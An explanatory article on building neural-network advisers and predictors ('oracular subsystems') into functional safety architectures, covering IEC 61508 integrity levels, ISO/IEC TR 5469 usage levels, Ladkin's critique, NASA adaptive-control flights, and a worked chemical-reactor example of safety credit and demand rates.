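# Oracular subsystems in safety-related systems: how AI advice and predictions can be built into functional safety architectures

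## Functional safety and what an oracular subsystem is

An oracular subsystem, or oracle, is a component that answers questions about some domain for the rest of a system, while another program or a person acts on the answers. Today it is usually a trained neural network, which may predict how a process will develop, classify objects in camera images, or recommend a setting. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) introduced the term while criticising ISO/IEC TR 5469, a guidance document on AI in safety-related systems that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in January 2024. Functional safety, an engineering discipline with its own vocabulary, addresses whether such a component may be used in a machine that can hurt people.

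### The vocabulary of functional safety

IEC (2022) defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. A device that cuts off a steam boiler's fuel when the pressure climbs too high fits this definition. The boiler's thick steel shell also makes it safer, but isn't part of functional safety because it doesn't respond to anything. IEC 61508 is the main international standard for such devices when they use electrical, electronic or programmable parts. The current edition is the second, published in 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the third as expected in early 2027.

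The boiler is the *equipment under control*, the machine or plant whose hazards the engineers have to deal with. An ordinary burner controller holds the steam pressure near its set value, and IEC 61508 treats that controller as separate from the equipment. The hazardous event is a burst shell. To prevent it, the engineers fit a trip, which consists of a pressure sensor, some logic and a valve that shuts off the fuel when the pressure passes a limit. The trip performs a *safety function*, which brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, in respect of one specific hazardous event. This trip does not protect against a low water level, which needs its own safety function. Each time the pressure reaches the limit, it places a *demand* on the trip.

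TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), repeats the order of priority in IEC 61508: first a design that is safe in itself, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Functional safety belongs to the second step, so a trip is a second line of defence.

The *IEC61508 Guide* explains that engineers have to specify what a safety function does and how likely it is to do it. The first requirement, for example that the fuel valve must close within two seconds of the pressure passing 12 bar, comes from a hazard analysis, and the second comes from a risk assessment. For a trip that rarely has to act, the measure is the *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the chance that the function fails when it is needed. Suppose the burner controller lets the pressure run away once in ten years, the shell would then burst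 without the trip, and the trip has a PFD of 0.005. The expected frequency of a burst is 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year, or once in 2,000 years.

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs) by the failure probability it permits. Each band in LLM-Coding's *IEC 61508 SIL Levels* spans a factor of ten, and the right-hand column below restates the bands as the average number of demands per failure.

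| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Demands per failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | more than 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | more than 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 |

The boiler trip has a PFD of 0.005, which falls in the SIL 2 band. These figures apply to functions that face a demand once a year or less. For functions that operate more often or continuously, such as vehicle steering, IEC 61508 uses the frequency of dangerous failures per hour instead.

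A safety integrity level requires more than a low probability of failure, because equipment fails in two ways. A relay in the boiler trip may weld shut after years of service, which is a *random* failure. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but records of many relays show how often they do, and a second relay gives real protection. Alternatively, the engineer who programmed the trip may have confused two units of pressure and set the limit too high. This causes a *systematic* failure, which results from a fault in specification, design or data. It recurs whenever the same circumstances do, and only a design change removes it. A second trip with the same program would not help, because it would fail at the same moment.

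Introductory sources differ slightly on how the levels relate to random and systematic failures. IEC describes safety integrity as covering both, and characterises it by a low probability of failure. The software company itemis holds that the numbers apply only to random hardware failures, since nobody can meaningfully assign a probability to a mistake in a specification, and that IEC 61508 addresses systematic faults by requiring stricter methods of specification, design and checking at higher levels. The two accounts are compatible because the aim is to limit all dangerous failures, with the calculation covering random ones and the required methods covering systematic ones. A PFD calculated from the wear of relays and valves is therefore not enough to claim SIL 2 for a trip with carelessly written software.

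This matters for neural networks because their wrong answers are systematic failures. A network with fixed weights (the numbers set by training) generally gives the same answer to the same input every time. If the answer is wrong, the cause lies in the training data or the design, and the fault remains until someone retrains or replaces the network. An accuracy of 99% on a test set depends on how often difficult inputs appear in that set, so a different mix of inputs would give a different figure. Strict engineering methods, the usual defence against systematic failure, are also hard to apply to neural networks. In Ladkin's account, engineers can mostly verify the older, symbolic kind of AI with standard software techniques, but the techniques in IEC 61508 do not work for software whose inner workings are hard to analyse. Statistical evaluation is possible in theory but remains controversial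 for safety-related software.

### A model and something that queries it

Ladkin arrived at his term by paraphrasing TR 5469. According to the passage he quotes, the capability of AI often comes from a model combined with an algorithm. The model represents the information the application needs, such as how to tell inputs apart. The algorithm uses the model and its own inputs to infer something, such as a prediction. Ladkin describes the model as a store of knowledge and the algorithm as a way to query it, and concludes that the model is "an oracle for the domain about which it represents knowledge".

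Ladkin defines a domain as a collection of types of object, either mathematical ones or representations of real things, together with their properties, relations and operations. A domain has a language for asking questions and making assertions, and a model is a computational means of answering the questions and deciding whether the assertions are true. A model need not be a neural network. Ladkin's own examples include theorem provers, which are programs that search for mathematical proofs. Some provers pass every question in a particular area, such as whole-number arithmetic, to a specialised decision procedure and use its answer to continue the proof. The decision procedure is a very good oracle. A neural network that picks out anomalies in medical scans is also an oracle, but its domain is much vaguer. Ladkin also defines precision, accuracy and traceability as properties of models, which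 bear on how to specify an oracle. He sets large language models aside, though his definition would include one that answers an engineer's questions about a plant.

Adding a forecasting network to the boiler shows how the parts work together. Sensors measure pressure, water level, fuel flow and steam draw. A program combines the readings into a description of the boiler's present state, including how fast each quantity is changing. It then queries the network for the pressure in five minutes if the burner stays as it is. The network returns 11.6 bar. This prediction does not change the boiler by itself. Something else has to compare it with a limit, decide whether to turn down the burner, and act on that decision. A query does not have to be typed by a person. If the program repeats a request every ten seconds, each repetition is a query.

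An oracular subsystem's answer may go to another program, a safety function or a person. The burner controller, for example, could use a forecast of high pressure as one of its inputs and lower the flame in anticipation. Engineers could also let the trip, a safety function, shut off the fuel when high pressure is either forecast or measured. Or a person could read the forecast on a screen. TR 5469 describes an aid of this last kind, a simulation that gives a human supervisor "what if" information about the outcomes of different decisions. The same error in a forecast can have quite different effects in these three cases.

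On 18 March 2018, an experimental automated car belonging to Uber struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. As Ladkin recounts, the sensors had detected her and the system had registered an obstacle, but its classification kept changing and resetting in the five seconds before the collision. Uber's braking system did not act until a fraction of a second before the impact. Uber had disabled the car maker's automatic braking, which might have acted independently, in favour of its own system. In the terms used here, the car had an oracle that gave unstable answers, a user of those answers that did not brake in time, and no backup for either.

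The word "oracle" has two other meanings in related fields. In software testing, a test oracle is the source of information a tester uses to decide whether a test has passed or failed. In writing on advanced AI, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used "oracle AI" for a hypothetical, very capable system whose makers confine it to answering questions in order to keep it under control. An oracular subsystem, by contrast, is part of a larger machine and may have quite modest capabilities.

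### Adaptive control as the contrasting case

Ladkin drew the picture of model and query to show where it fails. His counter-example is adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own behaviour while the machine runs, so that, for instance, an aircraft with a jammed control surface still responds to the pilot in the usual way. Experimental aircraft have used neural networks for this.

He compares two block diagrams. In the first, which he bases on the wording of TR 5469, inputs flow into a model. An algorithm, which may also have other inputs, queries the model, receives information back and outputs a prediction. In the second, which shows adaptive control, sensors register the state of a vehicle and its surroundings, and a model combines their readings. The adaptive controller uses this information to command the actuators, the motors and hydraulic cylinders that produce movement.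 The sensors then register the change in the vehicle's state, and the loop repeats.

Both diagrams contain a model that holds information about the vehicle and its surroundings, so Ladkin considers whether the controller could be the algorithm. He finds that the controller sends no queries, because the design fixes in advance what information it receives, and that all its inputs come through the model. He is willing to treat both points as a special case of the query picture. However, he calls it an irreconcilable difference that the controller outputs commands while the algorithm outputs a prediction.

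On its own, that argument is weaker than it sounds, because the sentence he quotes gives a prediction only as an example of what the algorithm may infer, and Ladkin notes that he has not explored other examples. A defender of TR 5469 could call a rudder command another inferred output. His better argument is about where the AI is located. In the quoted wording, the knowledge is in the model, and the algorithm resembles an ordinary software library. It contains little knowledge of the application's goals, plays no functional safety role itself, and engineers can often assure it with the existing principles of IEC 61508. An adaptive controller is the opposite in each respect: it contains the neural network, embodies the application's goals, and may directly cause harm if it gives a wrong command.

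Ladkin argues that, for an oracle, the safety engineer needs to know which queries the rest of the system will make and whether the model is accurate on those. An adaptive controller has to be accurate on every input in its operating envelope, which is a much larger task. Whoever uses an oracle's answer can also check, delay or ignore it before anything moves. With an adaptive controller, Ladkin points out, any safety function that protects against a bad command has to go between the controller and the actuators.

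Ladkin takes two examples from NASA, but only one supports his argument. The first began in July 1989, when a DC-10 airliner lost the use of all its control surfaces and the crew steered it to Sioux City, Iowa, by varying engine thrust. NASA later built a system that could fly the DC-10's successor, the MD-11, by thrust alone. NASA's *PCA Emergency Landing System May Make Air Travel Safer* (2001) explains the principle: more thrust makes the aircraft climb, less makes it descend, and more on one side than the other makes it turn. A NASA pilot landed an MD-11 this way in August 1995. According to Ladkin, a deep neural network that was trained beforehand and kept learning in flight translated the pilots' ordinary control inputs into thrust commands.

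*Development and Flight Test of an Emergency Flight Control System* (Burcham, Burken and colleagues, 1997), written by the engineers who built the system, instead describes conventional feedback laws made up of gains, limits and integrators, with no neural network. The pilot selects a ground track with an autopilot knob. The computer subtracts the measured track from the selected one and converts the error into a target bank angle. It compares that target with the measured bank angle, adds feedback from the roll and yaw rates to damp oscillations, and calculates a difference in thrust between the two wing engines. The MD-11 is a good example of a closed control loop, but it provides no evidence about using AI in one.

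NASA flew the NF-15B, a modified fighter, with neural networks in its flight control loop. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes three small networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. Each is essentially a weighted sum of inputs such as the current command and the remaining error. Every 0.0125 seconds, a learning rule compares the aircraft's response with that of an ideal reference model and, if the error exceeds a threshold, adjusts the weights to reduce it.

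Even here the network controls the actuators only indirectly. It corrects a command for angular acceleration, and a conventional controller then uses a simplified model of the aircraft's aerodynamics to calculate the positions of the control surfaces. Ladkin's introduction describes adaptive control in much the same way, but his block diagram combines the network and the controller into one box. The designers also restricted the size of the network's weights and put limits and safety monitors in a separate flight-critical processor.

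In the tests the flight computers froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the control in pitch and roll, and two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft. With it frozen, a pitch command produced half the expected pitching moment and considerable unwanted roll. Adaptation generally improved the response in pitch, but in roll it introduced a tendency to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other. This fault arises from the loop as a whole, so checking the network's answers one at a time against correct ones would not reveal it. The flight results support Ladkin's view that a network in a feedback loop needs a different analysis from an oracle.

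### Which text Ladkin criticised

Ladkin cites the January 2024 edition of TR 5469, but the phrase on which the critique rests, "an algorithm and a model", does not occur in the corresponding clause of that edition, 8.1.2. In the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, the capability of AI comes from "an AI model and parameters of the model". The part that holds the knowledge, formerly called the model, is now called the parameters, and the part that computes a result, formerly called the algorithm, is now called the model. "Algorithm" now means the procedure that produces the parameters during training.

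Ladkin seems to have worked from a June 2022 draft of TR 5469. He prints the draft's clause 8.1.2 in an appendix, and his quotations match the draft's wording. Other details also suggest that he used a draft. He objects that TR 5469 does not define "model", whereas the published edition defines "AI model". He places the passage on the algorithm's limited role in clause 7.2, though his appendix has it in 8.1.2. His references have access dates in July and August 2023, some months before TR 5469 was published.

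The new wording answers part of the objection. It drops the statement that the algorithm plays no functional safety role, which Ladkin rightly found absurd for a controller, and instead requires a demonstration that the model functions correctly. The new terms also fit the NF-15B, with the weighted sum as the model, the weights as its parameters and the correction as its output. They fit the idea of an oracle less well, because a model that reads its own parameters is not querying anything. It makes more sense to call the whole trained model, including its parameters, the oracle, and to treat the query as coming from the program outside it.

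Ladkin's conclusion that TR 5469 does not apply as it stands to adaptive control is also too strong for the published text. The document's scope explicitly includes conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, which is the arrangement he recommends. However, its guidance on controllers that learn in operation is mostly a warning. According to Clause 8.2, such systems can drift from their specification and are hard to validate. The document's example classification allows learning in operation only where the AI has no impact on a safety function.

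The point about feedback still holds. Clause 7.2 shows an AI system as three consecutive stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from it, and processing inputs into outputs. According to a note to the clause, the figure leaves out feedback, which arises when an AI system forms part of a repeating cycle of decisions or when its outputs alter its surroundings. Adaptive control systems fit both descriptions.

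An oracle can also become part of a feedback loop. If the boiler's control program adjusts the burner after every forecast without a further check, each forecast affects the pressure on which the next one depends. The network still only answers questions, but a safety engineer would have to analyse the network, the control program and the boiler together.

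## Deciding where the answers go and how much safety rests on them

The boiler forecast could go to the burner controller, the trip or a person. Engineers have to choose where an oracle's answers go before they specify or test it, because the choice determines how much *safety credit* the oracle needs. Safety credit is the amount of risk reduction that a safety argument claims for a component. If the engineers claim any for the oracle, they need evidence for that amount. If they claim none, they don't have to prove that its answers are right, but they still have to consider what happens when the answers are wrong.

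### A reactor and three places for its oracle

In a hypothetical chemical reactor, two liquids react in a closed vessel and give off heat, which cooling water carries away. One liquid is in the vessel from the start, and a valve feeds in the other gradually. If the cooling fails while the feed continues, the temperature rises, the reaction speeds up and gives off more heat, and the pressure can eventually rupture the vessel.

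The cooling fails 0.2 times a year, or once every five years. A relief valve, which opens at high pressure, has a PFD of 0.01. With the relief valve alone, the vessel would rupture 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 times a year. The tolerable frequency is 0.00001 a year, 200 times lower. The engineers therefore add an automatic trip that stops the feed when the temperature passes a limit. Its PFD has to be 1/200, or 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band.

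The oracle is a neural network that forecasts the reactor's peak temperature 20 minutes ahead and recommends a feed rate. The engineers could place it in three ways:

- **Adviser without credit.** The operators or the ordinary feed controller receive the recommendation. The conventional trip stays as it is and has to achieve its PFD of 0.005 without help from the oracle.
- **Part of the trip.** The trip compares the forecast, instead of the measured temperature, with the limit. It can then act earlier, but a forecast that is too low leaves the feed running.
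- **Second channel beside the trip.** The oracle can stop the feed through separate equipment, while the conventional trip continues to watch the measured temperature. Either channel is enough to stop the feed.

Safety depends most on the oracle when it is part of the trip. Even if the sensors, logic and valve never failed, the oracle could be allowed to miss at most one cooling failure in 200. The reactor would take 1,000 years to have 200 cooling failures, so its own operating record could never show that the oracle meets this limit. If the oracle is in a second channel instead, a cooling failure it misses matters only if the conventional trip also fails.

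### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 gives an example scheme for sorting such designs by usage level, which describes the AI's role, and technology class, which describes how far engineers can assure the AI. The right-hand column below applies the six usage levels to the reactor.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | The forecast can trigger the trip |
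| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network warns technicians that a trip sensor is drifting |
| B1 | Only in development, with automated decisions possible in the resulting function | A learning tool generates the trip logic |
| B2 | Only in development, without automated decisions | A tool suggests test cases to the engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with a possible indirect effect on it | The adviser changes how often the trip has to act |
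| D | Outside the safety function and without effect on it, because of segregation and control of the AI's behaviour | A separate computer forecasts product purity for the laboratory |

Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology only partly fits those standards, but engineers can identify additional methods that provide the missing safety properties. No such methods are known for class III technology. A single component can contain elements from several classes. In TR 5469, the C++ libraries that carry out a neural network's arithmetic are an example of class I, while a deep learning model is more likely to belong to class II or III.

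At levels A1 to C, engineers can use class I technology by following the existing standards. For class II technology, they must also meet further requirements, which they choose for the application from the testing, architecture and development techniques in TR 5469. Class III technology has no accepted route at any of these levels. At level D, the existing standards are enough for all three classes. Engineers must assure the separation between the AI and the safety function, which they can usually do by conventional means.

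Class III lacks a route partly because it is defined as whatever nobody yet knows how to assure. It also lacks one because a safety argument needs evidence about a component to support a claim about the risk it removes, and the usual software methods supply little such evidence for a trained network. The network has no complete specification, and inspecting its weights doesn't show how it will treat an unfamiliar input. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), equivalents of methods such as mathematical proof and comprehensive testing are missing or unfinished. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, advises filling this gap with alternative safety arguments.

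A network can still move out of class III. Its class depends on the properties that the application needs, so engineers may be able to narrow the task until known methods are sufficient. For example, a forecaster is easier to assure if it only has to handle one recipe in one well-instrumented reactor, rather than any reaction in any plant.

The second channel's usage level depends on how much risk reduction the engineers credit to it, as well as on how it is wired. A note in TR 5469 assigns level C to any AI technique that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. The second channel fits that description if the engineers claim no credit for it. If they rely on it to meet the rupture target, its failure becomes critical and A1 is the natural level.

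Level C is strict. It includes any adviser without credit that changes the demand rate, and a class III adviser at level C has no accepted route. Engineers therefore have an incentive to claim level D instead. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. It proposes an adviser for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen, which starts working when hydrogen leaks. A group of small neural networks estimates the leak rate from the first ten seconds of sensor readings. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, then forecasts how the gas will spread. Operators can use the forecast to act before the hydrogen reaches 4% of the air, the lowest concentration that can burn. If it reaches 4%, an independent, conventional system shuts down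 the refuelling.

Flehmig and colleagues assign the adviser to level D because the shutdown works whatever the AI predicts. However, they also intend the forecasts to help operators avoid shutdowns, which would reduce the demand rate. Level C seems to fit better, because TR 5469's example of that level is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate. Separating the AI from the shutdown protects the shutdown's ability to act, but does not control how often the shutdown is needed. The separation is also incomplete in this design, because both systems can use the same hydrogen sensors, and a faulty sensor could give both wrong readings.

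The test results support using the forecasts as additional information more than using them in the shutdown itself. Flehmig and colleagues used data from experiments and simulations of a 5.8-metre channel because they knew of no open data from a ship's compartment. The forecasts of hydrogen concentration were off by about 1.8 percentage points on average. That error is large compared with a 4% limit, but the average includes much higher concentrations, where the same error would matter less.

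TS 22440, which will be more binding than TR 5469, was still a draft when Flehmig and colleagues wrote in October 2026. The comment period for its volume of worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026.

### Two policies on safety credit

TR 5469 helps engineers classify a design but leaves open how much credit they should seek for the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish two views. Under a pure *dependability* view, engineers give the AI no credit. They assume that it may fail and surround it with guards that they can assure conventionally. Under a pure *trustworthiness* view, they give the AI full credit, which its developers justify through careful training, testing, analysis and internal restrictions. Bloomfield and Rushby work mainly from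 the dependability view.

They argue for it first from the limits of testing. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failure, the chance that it will run that long again without failure is only about 50%. A catastrophic failure in an airliner must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take roughly a billion hours, or 115,000 years.

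Aircraft makers can make such claims because they also understand their designs. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical method in which this understanding lets engineers conclude more from the same tests. If design analysis makes engineers 95% confident that a system has no faults, a given number of failure-free hours can support confidence in about ten times as many further hours without failure. Nobody understands a trained network well enough to justify such confidence at the outset, so its test results also support less.

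The dependability view has a long precedent, since engineers have used bought-in software of uncertain quality in critical systems in much the same way. It also helps when developers retrain the network, because the evidence for a conventional trip never depended on the network's accuracy and so remains valid. The engineers still have to check whether the new version changes the demand rate.

The trustworthiness view is most persuasive where no simple guard exists. A guard that keeps a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles has to detect those vehicles, which usually requires machine learning. Engineers who give machine learning no credit therefore cannot claim that such a guard works. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and conclude that such systems need both views.

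The argument from testing is also weaker when the target is modest. If engineers ran about 600 independent, representative demands and the oracle handled every one correctly, they could claim a PFD below 0.005 with 95% confidence. A good simulator could run them in days. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that even this kind of test is demanding. The engineers have to select the cases at random from an accurate description of real operation, reproduce the real environment, and judge each result correctly. If the simulator misrepresented how the reactor's cooling fails, 600 successes would be very weak evidence for the claimed PFD.

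Another objection to the trustworthiness view is that its advocates often don't realistically assess what harm is possible and how much confidence is needed. A weakness of the dependability view is that a guard can catch an error only if the engineers can define what counts as one, which is easy for a reactor with a known temperature limit but much harder for a system that has to interpret a street scene.

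Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum between the two views because engineers can claim different amounts of credit and arrange guards in layers. The first guard may use machine learning to perceive its surroundings. A simpler or different system guards the first guard, and the last layer is conventional engineering. Engineers might claim modest credit for the machine learning in the first layer and much more for the last layer.

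The reactor belongs near the dependability end of the spectrum, since a thermometer and a feed valve are enough to detect and stop most dangerous temperature rises. It would stay there if the oracle only gave advice and received no safety credit. Using the oracle as a second channel with a modest claim would move the reactor further from that end, and putting the oracle inside the trip would move it further still.

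### How advice without credit can raise the risk

An adviser can change the plant's risk even when it is given no credit for reducing risk. Suppose the operators follow the oracle's advice, and this prevents 80% of the upsets that cooling failures would otherwise cause. The remaining demand on the trip is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 a year. But suppose bad advice, such as a feed rate too high for partly blocked cooling pipes, also causes 0.3 new upsets a year. Total demand then rises to 0.34 a year. The rupture frequency becomes 0.34 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.000017 a year, or 1.7 times the tolerable value, even though the trip and the relief valve are as reliable as before.

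The table compares this case with three others. The last column gives the PFD the trip would need to meet the target.

| Case | Demands a year | Ruptures a year | PFD needed from the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0.2 | 0.00001 | 0.005 |
| Adviser averts 80% of upsets and causes none | 0.04 | 0.000002 | 0.025 |
| Adviser averts 80% and causes 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.000017 | 0.0029 |
| Engineers count the 0.3 new upsets but no averted ones | 0.5 | 0.000025 | 0.002 |

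An adviser that averts 80% of the original upsets keeps the risk within the target only if its bad advice causes no more than 0.16 new upsets a year, or about one every six years. Even if the adviser averted every upset caused by cooling failures, the 0.3 new upsets a year would still produce 0.000015 ruptures a year, which is above the target.

If the oracle made one recommendation a minute, it would make about 526,000 a year. If just one in 1.75 million led to an upset, the oracle would cause 0.3 upsets a year. An error rate this low could easily go unnoticed in ordinary accuracy figures.

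The last row of the table shows the strict form of the no-credit policy, which counts the upsets caused by bad advice but ignores those the adviser averts. An engineer who counts the averted upsets is claiming credit for reducing demand from cooling failures by a factor of five, and that claim needs evidence. Without that evidence, the engineers would have to improve the trip to a PFD of 0.002 or reduce the number of upsets from bad advice, for instance with an output guard that blocks unsafe feed rates. The trip would stay in the SIL 2 band in either case, so checking only its SIL would not reveal the change.

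These calculations also assume that the trip and relief valve handle both kinds of upset equally well, which may be optimistic. If bad advice lets a large amount of unreacted liquid build up in the vessel, the reaction can continue after the trip has stopped the feed.

Car makers face a similar problem. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation occurs, and how well people can control it. Low combinations are rated QM (quality management), which means ordinary quality processes are enough and no safety integrity requirement applies. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI components with this rating can still create hazards.

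Their example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. An AI perception component helps determine whether the car is on a suitable road. If the car is on a similar road beside a motorway, the component may misidentify that road as the motorway. The car then offers the feature and the driver accepts. Because the feature was not designed for that road, the car may calculate a wrong path, leave its lane and hit another vehicle.

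Abbaspour and colleagues rate this event S2 under ISO 26262, meaning severe injuries that people will probably survive. They also rate it QM, meaning no safety requirement, because the situation is uncommon and the driver remains responsible. They then analyse it under ISO 21448, which covers hazards from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. Because the same severity and controllability ratings are both above zero, that standard requires an assessment of the remaining risk. They assume for the example that this risk is too high, so the exercise doesn't measure how dangerous such components are. It does show that a QM rating can depend on a driver whom the feature itself encourages to let go of the wheel. Similarly, a reactor adviser can look harmless because the analysis relies on a trip that the adviser may make necessary more often.

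### What IEC 61511 allows engineers to claim

IEC 61511 applies the principles of IEC 61508 to chemical plants and other process industries. It limits what engineers may assume about the basic process control system, the controller that keeps a plant within its normal range, when they have not built it to the standard. These limits are useful for assessing both the upsets that an oracle working through such a controller may cause and the protection it may provide.

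The first edition of the standard (IEC, 2003) did not let engineers assume that such a control system causes fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour, or about 0.09 a year, and the second edition (2016) keeps this limit. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, explains in the company's podcast that most companies round it to 0.1 a year for each control loop. He considers this pessimistic for the hardware but defends it because people often change control systems without formal review. He also points out that the limit is the boundary of SIL 1 for continuously operating functions, so anyone who assumes a lower rate is claiming SIL 1 performance without doing the work that SIL 1 requires.

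IEC did not write this rule for AI advisers, but both reasons for it apply to an adviser that changes the feed rate through the control system. A project that assumes its adviser will cause no upsets assumes more than IEC 61511 permits for an ordinary control loop. If the engineers instead treat the adviser as an additional source of 0.09 upsets a year and take no credit for those it averts, demand rises from 0.2 to 0.29 a year. The rupture frequency is then about 0.000014 a year, which is above the target.

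IEC also limits the risk reduction that can be claimed for a control system that serves as a protection layer. The risk reduction factor, which is one divided by the PFD, originally had to stay below 10. According to Kenexis, the 2016 edition allows a factor of exactly 10, which corresponds to a PFD of 0.1. Marszal gives the example of a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst. A trip would put out the flame, but restarting takes a long time, so many plants program the control system to turn the flame down to a minimum first. An oracle that lowers the reactor's feed before the trip has to act would do a similar job.

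The factor of 10 is a maximum that engineers have to justify. Kenexis adds that the layer must be specific to the hazard, independent, auditable, tested at suitable intervals, secure against tampering and subject to change control. If the reactor's second channel met all these conditions and earned the full factor, the trip would need a PFD of 0.05 instead of 0.005, provided the two channels failed independently. That would reduce the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The oracle channel would then have to stop the feed in at least nine out of ten real cooling failures, including types that are rare in its training data.

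The 2016 edition also limits how many parts of one accident sequence can depend on the same control system. As Kenexis explains, engineers may count either one initiating failure and one protection layer, or two protection layers if the upset starts outside that system. If a failed control loop stops the reactor's cooling water, the engineers could take credit for the oracle channel or for an operator's response to an alarm from the same control system, but not both. The oracle channel would also need its own sensors, because a forecast that relies on the failed loop's readings may fail too.

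An oracle inside the trip needs much more than this. The trip's PFD of 0.005 corresponds to a risk reduction factor of 200, so the engineers have to build it to IEC 61511. Under the first edition of IEC 61511, they can justify the trip's programmable controller by its record in earlier use, but for SIL 2 IEC explicitly excludes controllers that use artificial intelligence from this route. Otherwise they can develop the controller under IEC 61508, where they would again have to find methods that work for a neural network.

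## Specifying the questions and the answers required

Engineers often choose a neural network because they cannot write down the right answer for every input, and this also makes its requirements hard to write. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, notes that if engineers could state the expected behaviour for all possible inputs, they could probably program it without AI. An absolute requirement, such as "the forecast shall be correct", does not help, because no neural network meets it.

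Ladkin's test is more manageable, because it requires accuracy only on the queries the rest of the system will make. A system typically uses only part of what a model represents, so the engineers may have to specify far less than the whole domain. The test doesn't specify how accurate the answers have to be. Ladkin calls the connection with risk "the big question" and doesn't answer it.

### Precision, accuracy and traceability

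The three properties that Ladkin defines for models are:

- **Precision.** A domain is precise in so far as its questions have determinate answers in the real world, and otherwise vague. A model is as precise or vague as its domain.
- **Accuracy.** A model is accurate in so far as its answers agree with the real-world ones.
- **Traceability.** A model is traceable in so far as it can produce, on request, a chain of reasoning that shows its answers to be correct or justified.

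A decision procedure for whole-number arithmetic with addition does well on all three. For example, the question of whether some whole number added to itself gives 7 has one right answer, the procedure always finds it, and its steps can serve as a proof. But precision does not guarantee accuracy. Ladkin counts Bayesian networks, which represent how strongly different factors depend on each other, as precise models that may still be wrong.

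The network in his medical-scan example has to identify parts of the body from pixels and then pick out areas that deviate from normal. The domain is vague because "normal" has no sharp boundary, but the network may still be accurate, which people judge by experience, expert opinion and patient outcomes. It may also be traceable, if it can show which organs it identified and which areas it flagged as suspicious. A doctor can check the organs fairly precisely, but the flagged areas less precisely.

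In a vague domain, a model's measured error rate can depend on how the right answers are decided. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which three retinal specialists labelled the same images. When the researchers replaced the specialists' majority vote with a verdict they reached by adjudication, the same model's errors fell by 30%. An error limit for a vague domain therefore means little unless the specification also fixes who decides the right answer, and how.

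The reactor forecaster is a precise model by Ladkin's definition, because the vessel will reach some definite temperature, although he says that engineers use neural networks to build vague models. Its other output, the recommended feed rate, is vague until someone defines the "best" rate. The engineers could define it as the highest rate at which the forecast peak temperature stays below a chosen limit. A conventional program could then find that rate by querying the network about several feed rates, and the network would only have to forecast temperatures.

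### Requirements for the reactor forecaster

The engineers start by writing out each query in full. "The peak temperature 20 minutes ahead" could mean the temperature at the twentieth minute or the highest temperature until then. If the vessel gets dangerously hot after 12 minutes and then cools, only the highest temperature reveals the danger. The query must also specify what happens to the feed, because the peak depends on it. A usable version is "What is the highest temperature the vessel will reach in the next 20 minutes if the feed continues at its present rate?"

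The condition makes some answers impossible to check against plant records. If a high forecast leads the system to stop the feed, nobody learns what the peak would have been if the feed had continued. To judge those forecasts, the engineers need a simulator or runs in which nothing intervened.

If the program that searches for a feed rate tries ten rates a minute, it adds about 5.3 million queries a year, many about feed rates that the operators have never used. Because it selects the highest rate whose forecast looks safe, it also tends to pick cases where the forecast is too low. A forecaster that is accurate enough on the plant's actual feed rates may therefore not be accurate enough for this search.

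The next item to specify is the *operating domain*, the conditions and inputs for which the oracle is meant to be used. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text of TR 5469, engineers can bound it as a space of input data or as a profile of real-world use, and should set early measures of whether the data match it. Hawkins and colleagues suggest looking for variation within the domain, variation from outside influences such as the weather, and the known failure modes of the sensors. For the reactor, the domain might be one recipe, a vessel between 40% and 90% full, and cooling water between 5 and 25 °C. It must also include every cooling flow from full to none, because a domain that covered only normal production would exclude the events that the safety function exists to handle.

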